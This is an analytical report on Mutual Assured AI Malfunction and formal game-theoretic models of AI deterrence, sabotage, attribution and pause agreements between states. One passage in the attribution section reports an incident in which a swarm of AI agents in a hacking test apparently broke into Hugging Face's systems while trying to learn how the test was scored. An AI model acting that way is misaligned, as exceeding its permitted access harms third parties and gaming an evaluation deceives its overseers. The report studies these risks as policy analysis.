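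## The proposal to restrain AI development by threats of sabotage

The best-known attempt to apply deterrence to AI is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They predict that if a state makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds. A state that expects this should not make the attempt.

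Their argument starts from superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If only one state had such AI, it could develop weapons much faster than anyone else, perhaps including ones that would disable its rivals' nuclear forces. Its rivals would have little reason to trust a promise not to use these weapons. They would also be in danger if the state lost control of its AI, so they have a motive to act whether or not the project goes to plan. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say that the most plausible route to dominance is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research by themselves and design their own successors.

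A state would use mild forms of sabotage before harsher ones. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes escalation from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and physical attacks, and then to wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. To keep rivals from escalating by mistake, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to tell each other which projects they would attack, build data centres away from cities, avoid fortifying them, and let each other verify what they are used for.

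The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Under MAD, a state threatens to retaliate if attacked, whereas under MAIM the rival strikes before the AI project is finished. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and argue that critics should not judge MAIM by standards meant for retaliation.

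It is unclear whether MAIM is a forecast or a plan. Hendrycks and colleagues say it already describes the AI powers' situation. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the proposers write that they expect it to "become the default regime". Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, complain that the paper blurs the two claims.

The later defence by Hendrycks and Khoja distinguishes more clearly between what they predict and what they recommend. They call the default "unstructured preemption" and say that escalation is unavoidable if states are rational and take no cooperative measures. They expect states to be tempted to sabotage each other in any case, and they recommend measures to turn that temptation into stable deterrence. MAIM's defenders do not claim that restraint is each side's best choice by default, so an equilibrium argument for MAIM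 has to show that the recommended measures would make it so.

### A bid for dominance as a move in the deterrence game

The translation of the earlier game to AI development below is this report's own, as are all figures without a cited source. The Challenger now opens with a bid for dominance instead of a threat, and the Defender resists by sabotaging that bid.

| In the deterrence game | Under MAIM |
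|---|---|
| Challenger | A state that may bid for AI dominance |
| Defender | A rival that may sabotage the bid |
| Status quo | Nobody bids for dominance |
| Threat | A bid, such as starting an intelligence recursion |
| Acquiescence | The rival lets the project go ahead |
| Resistance | The rival sabotages the project |
| Capitulation | The Challenger gives up the project or accepts limits on it |
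| War | The Challenger retaliates and the conflict escalates |

A hard Defender would rather sabotage the project and risk war than be dominated by its rival. A government that expects to lose its independence is likely to be hard. It may be soft if it fears nuclear war more, or if it thinks it could catch up by stealing the finished model. A hard Challenger would rather fight than give up its project, perhaps because its leaders believe winning the race would be decisive, or because they would lose power if they gave in.

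Delaney, who works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy but writes in his own name, divides the argument into three premises in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. They fit this game well, with the United States as Challenger and China as Defender. He thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives about a 60 per cent chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI development by at least six months. If they do, he gives about a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three premises hold.

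That figure leaves out cases in which deterrence works without an attack. Delaney's conclusion covers threats as well as attacks, but he defines the second premise as requiring attacks that cause a real delay. If the United States held back because it expected an attack, and China therefore never launched one, deterrence would have succeeded but the premise would be false. In the game's terms, he has estimated the chance of capitulation and left out the status quo.

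Delaney also points out that the premises affect one another. China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate, and the United States is less likely to race if it expects that China would attack and that it would back down itself. In a game-theoretic model, the equilibrium would determine these probabilities. Delaney has to estimate them directly, which is reasonable for a forecast but means that we can't infer from his 25 per cent whether restraint is an equilibrium.

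The translation also helps with an objection by three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr. Hendrycks and Khoja quote them as saying that a state loses about as much by halting its own programme as by having it sabotaged, since either way it has no programme. In the running example, the Challenger loses 10 by backing down, and a soft Challenger holds back if the chance of resistance is above 1/2. If backing down instead leaves it no worse off than never having tried, the threshold rises to 1, and it bids unless resistance is certain. Even the Challenger that would lose only 1 in a war would now rather back down than fight. We should then expect states to try, suffer sabotage and try again.

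MIRI's author has seen roughly this in tabletop exercises where people play the American and Chinese governments. The two sides often sabotaged each other's projects covertly, and both kept developing AI, but more slowly. He calls this a limited sample.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state whose bid failed would lose more than the project. It would have had to spend heavily on protecting the project, and its rivals would take its refusal to negotiate as proof of hostile intentions. If these losses came to 2, the soft Challenger's threshold would be 10/12, or 0.83. The reply helps, but with modest extra losses the Challenger would still be willing to bid against a high chance of resistance.

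### Where the game fits badly

In the game, the Challenger makes one visible move. But AI projects grow gradually, and both Delaney and MIRI worry about "salami slicing", in which a state advances in steps too small to justify an attack. Suppose a hard Defender would lose 5 in a war and 10 if its rival came to dominate it. If the rival's bid comes in ten steps, each raising the chance of domination by 10 percentage points, each step adds only 1 to the Defender's expected loss. That is less than the 5 it would lose in a war, so a Defender that judges each step on its own never strikes.

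A Defender that looks ahead knows that it would lose 10 from the whole bid, but while it can still strike later, it gains by waiting, because the project might fail on its own. It therefore wants to strike at the last moment when sabotage would still work, but neither side knows when that is. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the Defender can use early, mild sabotage to signal to the rival that it has crossed a line. The single move then becomes a sequence of small tests, which is probably closer to how a real confrontation would go but is a different game from the one solved earlier.

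There are also more than two players, and each may be Challenger and Defender at once. Delaney suggests that Russia has more reason than China to sabotage American projects, because it can't compete in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja go further, saying that such a state might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. Extra Defenders can make resistance more likely. If two rivals each have an independent 1/2 chance of striking, the chance that at least one strikes is 3/4. But each may leave the strike to the other, since whoever strikes risks retaliation and both benefit.

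In the United States, private companies make many of the decisions about AI. Delaney expects the government to take a more active role if China starts attacking, which would make the United States act more like a single player. Until then, a company might start an intelligence recursion that its government neither ordered nor understood. The Defender would learn little about the government's resolve from such a bid, so its estimate of the probability that the Challenger is hard should change little. MIRI adds that a government might let its companies continue because it fears that any intervention would lose the race.

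Finally, a state that builds superintelligence could lose control of it and end up far worse off than if it had never tried. The deterrence game omits this risk, because acquiescence is always the Challenger's best outcome. If success is worth 10 and loss of control −90, a 10 per cent chance of losing control makes an unopposed bid worth nothing on average, and no threat of sabotage is needed to prevent it. RAND has built a formal model of the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) around a similar trade-off between the benefits of moving first and the risks of development. The danger of losing control also makes the Defender more willing to strike, so it favours restraint on both sides, provided that both governments believe in it. A Challenger that thinks its own engineers can control the system will still value an unopposed bid at 10.

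### Five uncertain inputs

The case for MAIM depends on at least five probabilities. Delaney gives figures that bear on some of them.

| Probability | Where it enters the game | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The project would bring dominance | What acquiescence is worth to each side | 70% that China would expect this |
| The rival would detect the project in time | Whether resistance is possible | No separate figure |
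| The rival would strike | The chance of resistance, R | 60%, counting only attacks that cause a six-month delay |
| Sabotage would work | What resistance does to the project | No separate figure |
| The victim would trace the attack | The risk the saboteur runs | No figure |

Sabotage stops a bid only if the rival detects the bid, strikes, and succeeds. If each step had an 80 per cent chance once the previous one had happened, sabotage would stop only about half of all bids.

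Wildeford and Delaney doubt that one state would get far enough ahead to dominate the others. When they wrote, AI was improving gradually, and they put China about six months behind the United States. They add that China could probably steal American models, and that states could protect their nuclear forces well enough to keep deterring attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a lead of months could become decisive once AI research was automated. A cautious government would have to take that possibility seriously, but Hendrycks and Khoja do not say how likely it is.

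In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps", at different speeds in different fields. He expects even brilliant discoveries to take years to test and manufacture. If he is right, no single project offers the kind of prize that MAIM is meant to deter states from seeking.

However, deterrence depends on what the Defender believes about dominance, and on what the Challenger thinks the Defender believes. Delaney's 70 per cent is about China's expectations, whether or not they would be correct. Mazarr reports that Chinese experts, by most accounts, do not see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching. An American government that relied on such accounts would expect little resistance to a bid for dominance. If Beijing had since changed its mind, the United States could start a project without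 realising that China was ready to attack the project.

Jason Ross Arnold makes the most detailed objection about detection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter more and is harder to see. He gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025 because it had needed much less infrastructure than its American rivals. Progress may also come too quickly for intelligence services to follow, and it may be spread across many laboratories and sites. Spying also creates tension, because a state that can watch a rival's project closely can often steal from it too.

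Missing a real bid for superintelligence could let a rival become dominant, but false alarms are also dangerous. Arnold imagines the United States mistaking a Chinese stockpile of chips, meant for a national cloud service, for such a bid. Suppose 5 per cent of the large projects a state watches are real bids, and its intelligence service flags 90 per cent of the real bids and 10 per cent of the others. Out of 1,000 projects, it would flag 45 real bids and 95 ordinary projects, so about two-thirds of its alarms would be false.

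A state that struck at every alarm would also give its rival less reason to hold back, because an ordinary project would still have a 10 per cent chance of being attacked. As in Ben-Haim's analysis of war, deterrence is weaker when the rival is unsure what will happen if it holds back.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility raises the odds of conflict, but say any race to superintelligence does too. They think a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to react, and that inspections would help. MIRI says the plan for inspections is circular, because states are supposed to obtain them by threatening sabotage, but may not be able to tell when to carry out the threat until they have them. Lax security at AI laboratories might partly solve this problem, since ordinary espionage could reveal enough to begin with, but it would help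 less if governments responded to the spying by tightening security.

Hendrycks and Khoja also defend vague red lines. They note that American generals have hinted at nuclear retaliation for a severe enough cyberattack without saying how severe, and that nobody has taken down the US power grid. The absence of such an attack, like an absence of crises between states, is only weak evidence that a threat worked. Vagueness about a red line also differs from vagueness about the response to crossing it. If a state doesn't know which AI projects its rivals will tolerate, it can't be sure that a modest project is safe, and may decide it might as well attempt an ambitious one.

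**Willingness to strike.** Even a government that has detected a bid may decide not to act. Wildeford and Delaney think that China might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. They cite the 2018 US nuclear posture review, which they say left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Physical attacks would be even more dangerous because, according to Delaney, the United States could not be sure that a long-range Chinese missile was carrying a conventional warhead. Norms are another obstacle, because governments regard training an AI model as legitimate and bombing a data centre as an act of war.

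Hendrycks and Khoja reply that norms follow strategic realities, and that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. Intelligence agencies already spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks, so the lower rungs of the ladder need no change in norms. This seems right for cyberattacks and covert sabotage, but it is less convincing for missile strikes. A Challenger protected against hackers has to worry only about the upper rungs.

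Critics argue that sabotage would slow a project without stopping it. MIRI notes that developers whose training run is damaged can go back to an earlier saved version, and that Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. Mazarr says that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja counter that data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground, and that a powerful state could block chip supply chains for months or years. Delaney adds that merely claiming to have hidden malicious code in a rival's model might leave the rival unable to trust it with military tasks.

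MIRI considers a delay too mild a penalty to outweigh the prospect of world domination. But if dominance depends on how far ahead a state is, a delay as long as its lead would remove that prospect, provided the saboteur kept advancing. Under mutual sabotage, both sides might slow down equally, and the Challenger would then keep its lead and reach dominance later.

### Who did it?

Whoever sabotages a project has to consider whether the victim could trace the attack. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2019) model this problem for cyberattacks in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*. They call the attacked state the defender, but under MAIM that state would be the Challenger, whose project a rival has sabotaged, so "victim" is clearer here.

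Their game has one victim and several potential attackers. At most one attacker, chosen at random, gets an opportunity to attack. It gains an amount x that only it knows if it attacks, and loses 1 if the victim retaliates against it. Here x is a payoff, not the updated probability it stood for earlier. The victim then sees a signal that may indicate an attack that never happened, miss a real one, or point to the wrong attacker.

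Retaliating against a given suspect brings the victim y if the suspect is guilty and y − 1 if it is innocent, where y is also private. If β is the probability of guilt after the signal, retaliation is worth

βy + (1 − β)(y − 1) = y − (1 − β).

The victim therefore retaliates when y is greater than 1 − β, the chance that the suspect is innocent. An attacker strikes when x is greater than the amount by which striking raises its risk of retaliation.

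Each attacker's behaviour affects the others through β. Suppose there are two suspects, the signal reveals only that an attack occurred, and y is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If both suspects attack equally often, each has a β of 1/2 and faces retaliation half the time. If one becomes three times as likely to attack as the other, the less aggressive suspect's β and risk of retaliation both fall to 1/4. It then attacks whenever it would gain more than 1/4, rather than more than 1/2. Baliga and colleagues show that when one attacker becomes more aggressive, this leads every attacker to strike more often, although the game still has only one equilibrium.

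Better attribution does not always reduce attacks. Fewer false alarms always strengthen deterrence, and so does better detection if it is independent of how well the victim can identify the attacker. But detecting more attacks that are hard to attribute can lead to more attacks, because the victim becomes more hesitant to retaliate against anyone.

Seeking too much certainty can also weaken deterrence. Suppose the victim retaliates whenever it is more than 75 per cent sure of a suspect's guilt, and a particular signal makes it 80 per cent sure. Without further investigation, it always retaliates after that signal. If further investigation would leave it certain half the time and 60 per cent sure the other half, a guilty attacker that produced the signal would face retaliation only 62.5 per cent of the time.

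A victim that can commit itself in advance deters every attacker more effectively. Baliga and colleagues advise it to concentrate extra retaliation on attackers who are easy to identify and respond most to the risk of punishment, even if others are more aggressive, rather than just promise harsher retaliation after every signal.

Poor attribution has an advantage for MAIM, because a state that expects to get away with sabotage is more willing to attempt it, which makes resistance more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage deters whoever is responsible. But they also rely on early sabotage to signal to a rival that it has crossed a line, which works only if the rival knows who attacked it and why. According to Baliga and colleagues, the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineers or domestic saboteurs for more than a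 year during the Stuxnet attack. An attack misattributed in this way can slow a project but cannot serve as a warning.

A victim may also retaliate against the wrong state. In 1998 the US Defense Department initially blamed Iraq for intrusions into its networks and sent a team to Abu Dhabi, where it found only servers that had relayed the attacks. Two teenagers in San Francisco and another in Israel were responsible. Some attackers deliberately encourage such mistakes. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics. Baliga and colleagues find that attackers are most likely to imitate rivals who are already aggressive or whose attacks are easy to detect and attribute. If China and the United States were openly threatening each other's AI projects, a third state could sabotage one country's project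 and expect the other country to get the blame.

AI agents are another possible source of an attack. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed an intrusion that had taken place from 11 to 13 July. According to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found only on 20 July that a swarm of its own agents had probably carried it out. The agents were taking part in a test of their hacking abilities, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

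The company running the agents took a week after the attack ended to identify them. A foreign government without access to OpenAI's records might have taken much longer, or never found out. But nobody seems to have been trying to frame another country, and one incident cannot show how long attribution usually takes. A week's delay would matter little if a recursion lasted a year, but it could be decisive if a government under attack had to choose its response within days.

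The possibility of an accident lowers β for every state the victim suspects, so the victim should be slower to retaliate. A state accused of sabotage could also claim that a company's agents caused the damage by accident, and its rival would have to decide whether to believe this claim.

A direct line between governments might help with such cases. Axios and Reuters reported that after a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, with the next exchange due by November. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". MAIM's proposers recommend talks of this kind, among other measures. Talks could let one side explain an accident before the other retaliated, but a state that had carried out covert sabotage would also have reason to call it an accident.

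### Vulnerability or resilience

MAIM's proponents want AI projects to remain vulnerable to attack so that no state can safely bid for AI dominance, but some critics want the projects better protected. Mazarr argues that MAIM inverts the logic of MAD, which kept the peace because neither side could disarm the other by striking first. His alternative, "Resilient Equilibrium", combines promises not to attack AI projects with better intelligence, continued investment in AI and much stronger protection for data centres and society. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise propose making the AI ecosystem more resilient, without trying to win the race or slow it.

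In the models, protection makes a surprise attack less rewarding, which reduces the temptation to strike first, but it also makes sabotage less likely to stop a bid for dominance, which makes bidding more attractive. The case for resilience is therefore stronger if Mazarr is right that no single bid could bring dominance. If one could, protecting data centres would remove the main obstacle to such a bid, and a rival might attack before the protection was finished.

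MIRI would instead move the red line to an earlier stage, such as the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Rivals could see a breach more easily and would have more time to respond. But states would have to give up some useful AI along with the dangerous kind, and a government that doubts the danger has little reason to accept that.

Governments have to choose between making AI projects vulnerable and making them resilient before they know who is right. Delaney notes that someone who prefers MAIM to an American race should want remote data centres but not the strongest cybersecurity, which would hide projects from rivals and make cyberattacks less effective. Someone with the opposite preference should want fortified data centres, training spread across many sites and threats of severe retaliation. He recommends research into verification in either case, because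 it would let governments enforce an agreement to slow down if they later wanted one.

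## Whether the AI deterrence equilibrium survives uncertain probabilities

Several recent formal models of the rivalry over advanced AI lead to different conclusions about whether states will hold back, mostly because what the players can do and know varies from model to model. Figures without a cited source are original calculations.

### Two models in which states do not hold back

The RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated than if both defected. Mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is for each side to sabotage the other. The threat of sabotage is supposed to keep the peace under MAIM, but in Root's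 one-shot game both sides carry it out.

Because sabotage is the best choice whatever the rival does, neither state has to estimate how likely an attack is. Uncertainty about the rival's intentions therefore cannot change the result, though uncertainty about the payoffs could. Root then adds repeated play, preemptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that AI might make possible, and finds that each makes the rivalry less stable. The finding about repeated play is surprising, since repeating a prisoner's dilemma often makes cooperation easier. Cooperation can return once the model includes risks to both sides that build up over time, such as misuse and misalignment.

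Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a shared risk does nothing to slow the race. Two identical states decide when to deploy AGI. Both know the probability π that it will be safe, which rises the longer they wait. A safe AGI is worth V to the state that deploys it, an unsafe one costs each state D, and deployment costs I. If the winner takes everything,

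leader's payoff = πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower's payoff = −(1 − π)D.

The follower suffers the same disaster as the leader, so D cancels out when a state compares leading with following. The state prefers to lead whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is. For example, if π is 0.8, V is 10, D is 90 and I is 1, leading is worth −11 and following is worth −18. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the cases where states deploy even though they expect a loss. With these values of π, D and I, the region covers every V between 1.25 and 23.75, and it grows as D grows.

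Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a state that does not strike first avoids the disaster, so a worse disaster makes striking less attractive. In the AGI race, holding back does not protect a state from disaster, and the loser has no second strike to threaten the winner with.

However, D cancels out only if the rival is certain to deploy when the state waits. Suppose the rival deploys with probability y, and otherwise nobody does and both states get 0. Waiting is then worth −18y, which is better than −11 if y is below 0.61. In general, a state deploys if

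πV − I > (1 − y)(1 − π)D.

Even at y = 0.99, a state would wait if its loss from the disaster exceeded 3,500, or 350 times the value of the prize, which is not an absurd figure for human extinction. Tan accepts that he is modelling a race already under way, in which each side expects the other to press ahead. He says a 2025 RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon covers the decision before the race begins, and that mutual restraint is stable in that model if the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first. A government that wants to know which model applies has to estimate y, which depends on what its rival expects it to do.

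Tan also considers states that disagree about π. Suppose each thinks its own AGI would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7. Following is then worth −27 to each instead of −18, so the advantage of leading grows from 7 to 16. With this disagreement, a worse disaster makes each state hurry more. The two states cannot both be right, but neither can easily inspect the other's work, so the disagreement could last.

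### Models in which restraint can hold

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models two states that each choose whether to race or pause. A state that pauses can still win in this model, so pausing can reduce the chance of disaster. If losing control of superintelligence would be harmful enough, both states pause out of self-interest. If it would be less harmful, there may be two equilibria, one where both pause and one where both race. In other cases, only the state that is behind races, or both do.

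They find that moderate uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence makes pausing rational in more cases, because neither state can count on winning. But they fix the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15 per cent and assume both states know it. The level of risk affects when a state will pause. At 15 per cent, a state that is sure to win if it races and gets nothing if it pauses will pause only if a catastrophe would be more than 5.7 times as bad as a safe win would be good.

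Roussel and colleagues also cite forecasts of around 5 per cent for human extinction and a survey estimate of 31 per cent for bad or extremely bad outcomes. For a state to prefer pausing, it must think a catastrophe would be more than 19 times as bad as a win is good if the risk is 5 per cent, and more than 2.2 times as bad if the risk is 31 per cent. A state that puts this ratio at ten would race on the 5 per cent estimate and pause on the other two.

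A pause can also rest on an agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader and a follower that agree to pause AI development and share the burden of monitoring. Either may then cheat by secretly continuing development. Each state gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply. A state that cheats gets 3.2 if the other does not find out in time, and 1.0 if the other does find out in time and restarts its own programme. Cheating therefore gains 0.7 or loses 1.5, so about a 32 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter it. At that level, 68 per cent of attempts to cheat would still succeed, so the agreement protects a state only if it has judged its rival's payoffs correctly.

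The agreement also becomes harder to keep over time. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a follower that starts cheating later catches up faster. It would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated from the start, but only 5.7 months if it began after two years. The other side then has less time to respond and must pay for closer monitoring. In Gan's main example, after 18.9 months monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. Mutual racing is always an equilibrium, even when an agreement is possible.

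Gan treats the payoffs as known but admits that two of the main inputs, the value of survival and the value of strategic control, are not based on evidence. If control is worth twice as much as he assumes, and nothing else changes, the required chance of detection rises to 50 per cent and the agreement fails within the first year. The conclusion that a pause gets harder to sustain is therefore more reliable than the estimate of when the agreement fails.

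Unlike these four models, *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) gives one state a hidden type. State A, which may gain a decisive advantage from AI, is either restrained or aggressive, and State B knows only the probability of each type. B sees a signal from A, then either waits or starts a preventive war in which each side loses c. If B waits and A exploits its advantage, B loses a larger amount, V_B.

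A restrained state cannot easily prove that it is restrained. If a costly signal would persuade B not to attack, an aggressive state would send it too and exploit its advantage later, because it would gain even more from avoiding war than a restrained state would. B therefore cannot tell the two apart by whether they spend money up front.

A penalty that A incurs only if it breaks its promise can work better. If the penalty is at least as large as anything A could gain from dominance, neither type breaks the promise, so B does not need to know which type it faces. But B must be confident that the penalty is large enough and that someone could still impose it on a dominant state. The equilibrium also assumes that B would treat a state that refused the penalty as aggressive. Bayes' rule does not require that belief, because neither type refuses.

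A restrained government may also lose power or change its mind. If the chance that A will turn aggressive and exploit its advantage is z, Patell and Guest show that B waits only if

z ≤ c / V_B.

They argue that real uncertainty makes reassurance easier. B may doubt that AI can bring decisive dominance, that A will get it, or that A would use it to destroy B. Suppose c is 3 and V_B is 10, so that B attacks if the danger is above 0.3. If B acts on its average estimates, puts each of the three probabilities at 0.6, and treats them as independent, the danger is only 0.22 and B waits. But if B can say only that each probability lies between 0.4 and 0.8, the danger could be as high as 0.51. A state that follows the maxmin rule, which judges each action by its worst case, would then attack, so uncertainty can also make a cautious rival harder to reassure.

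| Model | Players | What they are unsure of | Are the odds known? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root, one-shot game | United States and China | The rival's choice | Not needed, since sabotage is always best | Both sabotage |
| Tan | Two identical states | Whether AGI will be safe | Yes | Both race to deploy |
| Roussel and colleagues | A frontrunner and a laggard | Who will win, and whether control will fail | Yes | Both pause if losing control is costly enough |
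| Gan | A leader and a follower | Whether monitoring will catch a cheat in time | Yes | A pause can hold for a limited time |
| Patell and Guest | A possible dominant state and its rival | Whether the first state is aggressive | Yes | A large enough penalty prevents war |

### How likely sabotage has to be

None of these models gives the probability that MAIM depends on, but it is easy to derive. Let G be what a state gains from an unopposed bid for dominance, and L what it loses if a rival sabotages the bid, both measured from the status quo. If R is the chance of effective sabotage, a bid is worth (1 − R)G − RL, and the state holds back only if

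R > G / (G + L).

This is the hard Challenger's threshold from the deterrence game in a different notation.

| Gain from success, G | Loss from sabotage, L | Chance of effective sabotage needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.50 |

Mild sabotage can deter a bid for a vast prize only if the sabotage is almost certain to succeed. The rival has to detect the bid, decide to strike and stop the project. If these three steps are equally likely, each needs a probability of 97 per cent in the first row and 99.7 per cent in the second. The lower rungs of MAIM's escalation ladder are therefore unlikely to deter anyone who does not expect harsher attacks to follow.

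Nobody can estimate R that precisely. Patell and Guest note that authors disagree dramatically about how likely preventive conflict is, with Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end and a RAND group led by Zachary Burdette at the low end. If each of the three steps has a probability between 0.7 and 0.9, R could be anywhere from 0.34 to 0.73.

If the bidder's loss from sabotage, L, would be less than 37 per cent of its hoped-for gain, G, it bids at every value of R in this range. If L is more than 1.9 times G, it holds back at every value. Between those figures, the answer depends on the true probabilities or on how the bidder deals with not knowing them. A bidder that assigns each step a probability of 0.8 holds back if L is at least 95 per cent of G. A maxmin bidder assumes the highest R and holds back once L reaches 37 per cent of G, so it is much easier to deter.

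The three steps may also depend on the same facts. Suppose the rival has an even chance of having a spy inside the project. With a spy, all three steps are certain, and without one each has a probability of 0.6. Each step's probability then averages 0.8, but R averages 0.61, compared with 0.51 if the steps were independent. A bidder that multiplied the averages would underestimate the danger, though both figures are well below 0.91.

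Only the ratio of G to L matters, so halving the expected gain from a bid deters it as much as doubling the damage from sabotage. Evidence that superintelligence would be hard to control or slow to bring military advantages could therefore deter a bid as effectively as a threat, without risking war, provided the bidder believed the evidence.

### When caution leads to an attack

Deterrence also requires the rival to leave ordinary AI projects alone. Suppose the rival would lose 3 by sabotaging a project and 10 if the other state came to dominate it. Let d be the chance that a project the rival is watching would lead to domination. If the rival waits, it loses 10d on average, so it should sabotage the project if d is above 0.3. Patell and Guest's condition gives the same threshold.

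A rival that knows only that d is between 0.1 and 0.4 might act on the midpoint, 0.25. Its expected loss from waiting is then 2.5, less than the loss of 3 from sabotage, so it waits. A maxmin rival acts on the worst case, 0.4, where the expected loss from waiting is 4, so it sabotages the project. The same caution that keeps a state from starting a bid therefore leads a rival to attack a project that may not be a bid.

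Governments have considered such attacks before. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, though neither attack took place.

Preventive attacks would also weaken deterrence, as false alarms do. Let f be the chance that the rival sabotages a state that has made no bid, and suppose that this costs the state L as well. The state then holds back only if

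R > (G + fL) / (G + L).

With G and L both at 10, the required R rises from 0.5 when f is zero to 0.6 when f is 0.2. Deterrence depends on how much a bid raises the chance of sabotage. If the rival is equally likely to strike with or without a bid, no R is high enough.

So far the loss from sabotage has been certain, but sabotage might also start a war. Suppose a war would add 40 to the rival's losses, and the chance that sabotage starts one is between zero and 10 per cent. The worst case from striking is then a loss of 7, while the worst case from waiting is still 4, so the maxmin rival waits. It waits as long as it cannot rule out a 2.5 per cent chance of war. Doubt about whether sabotage would work also favours waiting. Even with no risk of war, this rival would not strike if the chance of success might be below 75 per cent.

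Too much fear of escalation, however, can stop the rival from answering a real bid. If a bid is certain to bring domination, the rival loses 10 by waiting. A maxmin rival then strikes only if its worst estimate of the chance of escalation is below 17.5 per cent. MAIM requires the rival to leave a doubtful project alone but attack an unmistakable bid, and a maxmin rival does both only if its worst estimate is between 2.5 and 17.5 per cent.

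A rival that acts on midpoints fits more easily into MAIM. It leaves the doubtful project alone whatever the risk of escalation. If it puts that risk at zero to 20 per cent, it attacks a project that is certainly a bid, because at the midpoint of 10 per cent its expected loss from striking is 7. The maxmin rival with the same range lets the bid succeed. A state considering a bid therefore needs to know both what its rival believes and how its rival handles uncertainty, and experiments on ambiguity suggest that people handle uncertainty in very different ways.

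### What the proposed remedies would change

Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed MAIM, call deterrence "potentially stable" but say it "could require care". Measures to strengthen it can change a probability, narrow the range of values a government considers possible for that probability, or turn private knowledge into common knowledge.

| Remedy | Probability it changes | Range it narrows | What becomes common knowledge |
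|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Raises the chance of detecting a bid | The chance that a project leads to domination | What inspectors find, if both sides see the results |
| Declared red lines | Raises the chance of a strike, if backing down is costly | Which projects the rival will tolerate | Where the line is, but not whether the rival will enforce it |
| Hotlines | Lowers the chance of escalation | What the other side intends, if it is believed | What each side has told the other |
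| Vulnerable siting | Raises the chance that sabotage works | How much damage an attack would do | That the data centres are exposed |

Monitoring is the most useful of these because it helps the rival distinguish bids from ordinary projects. It can both raise R and lower f. But inspections that narrow the rival's range for d can make a strike either less or more likely. If they narrow it from 0.1–0.4 to 0.2–0.28, even a maxmin rival waits. If they narrow it to 0.32–0.4, a rival that acts on the midpoint strikes too. Spying can also improve detection, but it does not deter a state that does not know its rival is watching.

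Disclosure can also harm the state that discloses. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) presents a game in which a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker can launch a major attack, a minor attack or none. If the attacker cannot tell which type of defender it faces, it launches a minor attack, and the defender receives a payoff of 2.

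The next version of the game adds an AI adviser that knows the defender's type, acts in the defender's interest, and can publish proof of that type. When the defender is strong, the adviser publishes the proof, the attacker stays away, and the defender gets 3. The attacker therefore treats silence as a sign of weakness. A weak defender suffers a major attack and gets −10, whatever the adviser does. On average the defender now gets −3.5. If the adviser could commit to staying silent, the defender would still get 2.

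With the same payoffs, disclosure hurts the defender on average whenever the probability that the defender is strong is above 1/4 but below 1, not just at even odds. Below 1/4, the attacker would launch a major attack even without disclosure, so disclosure helps.

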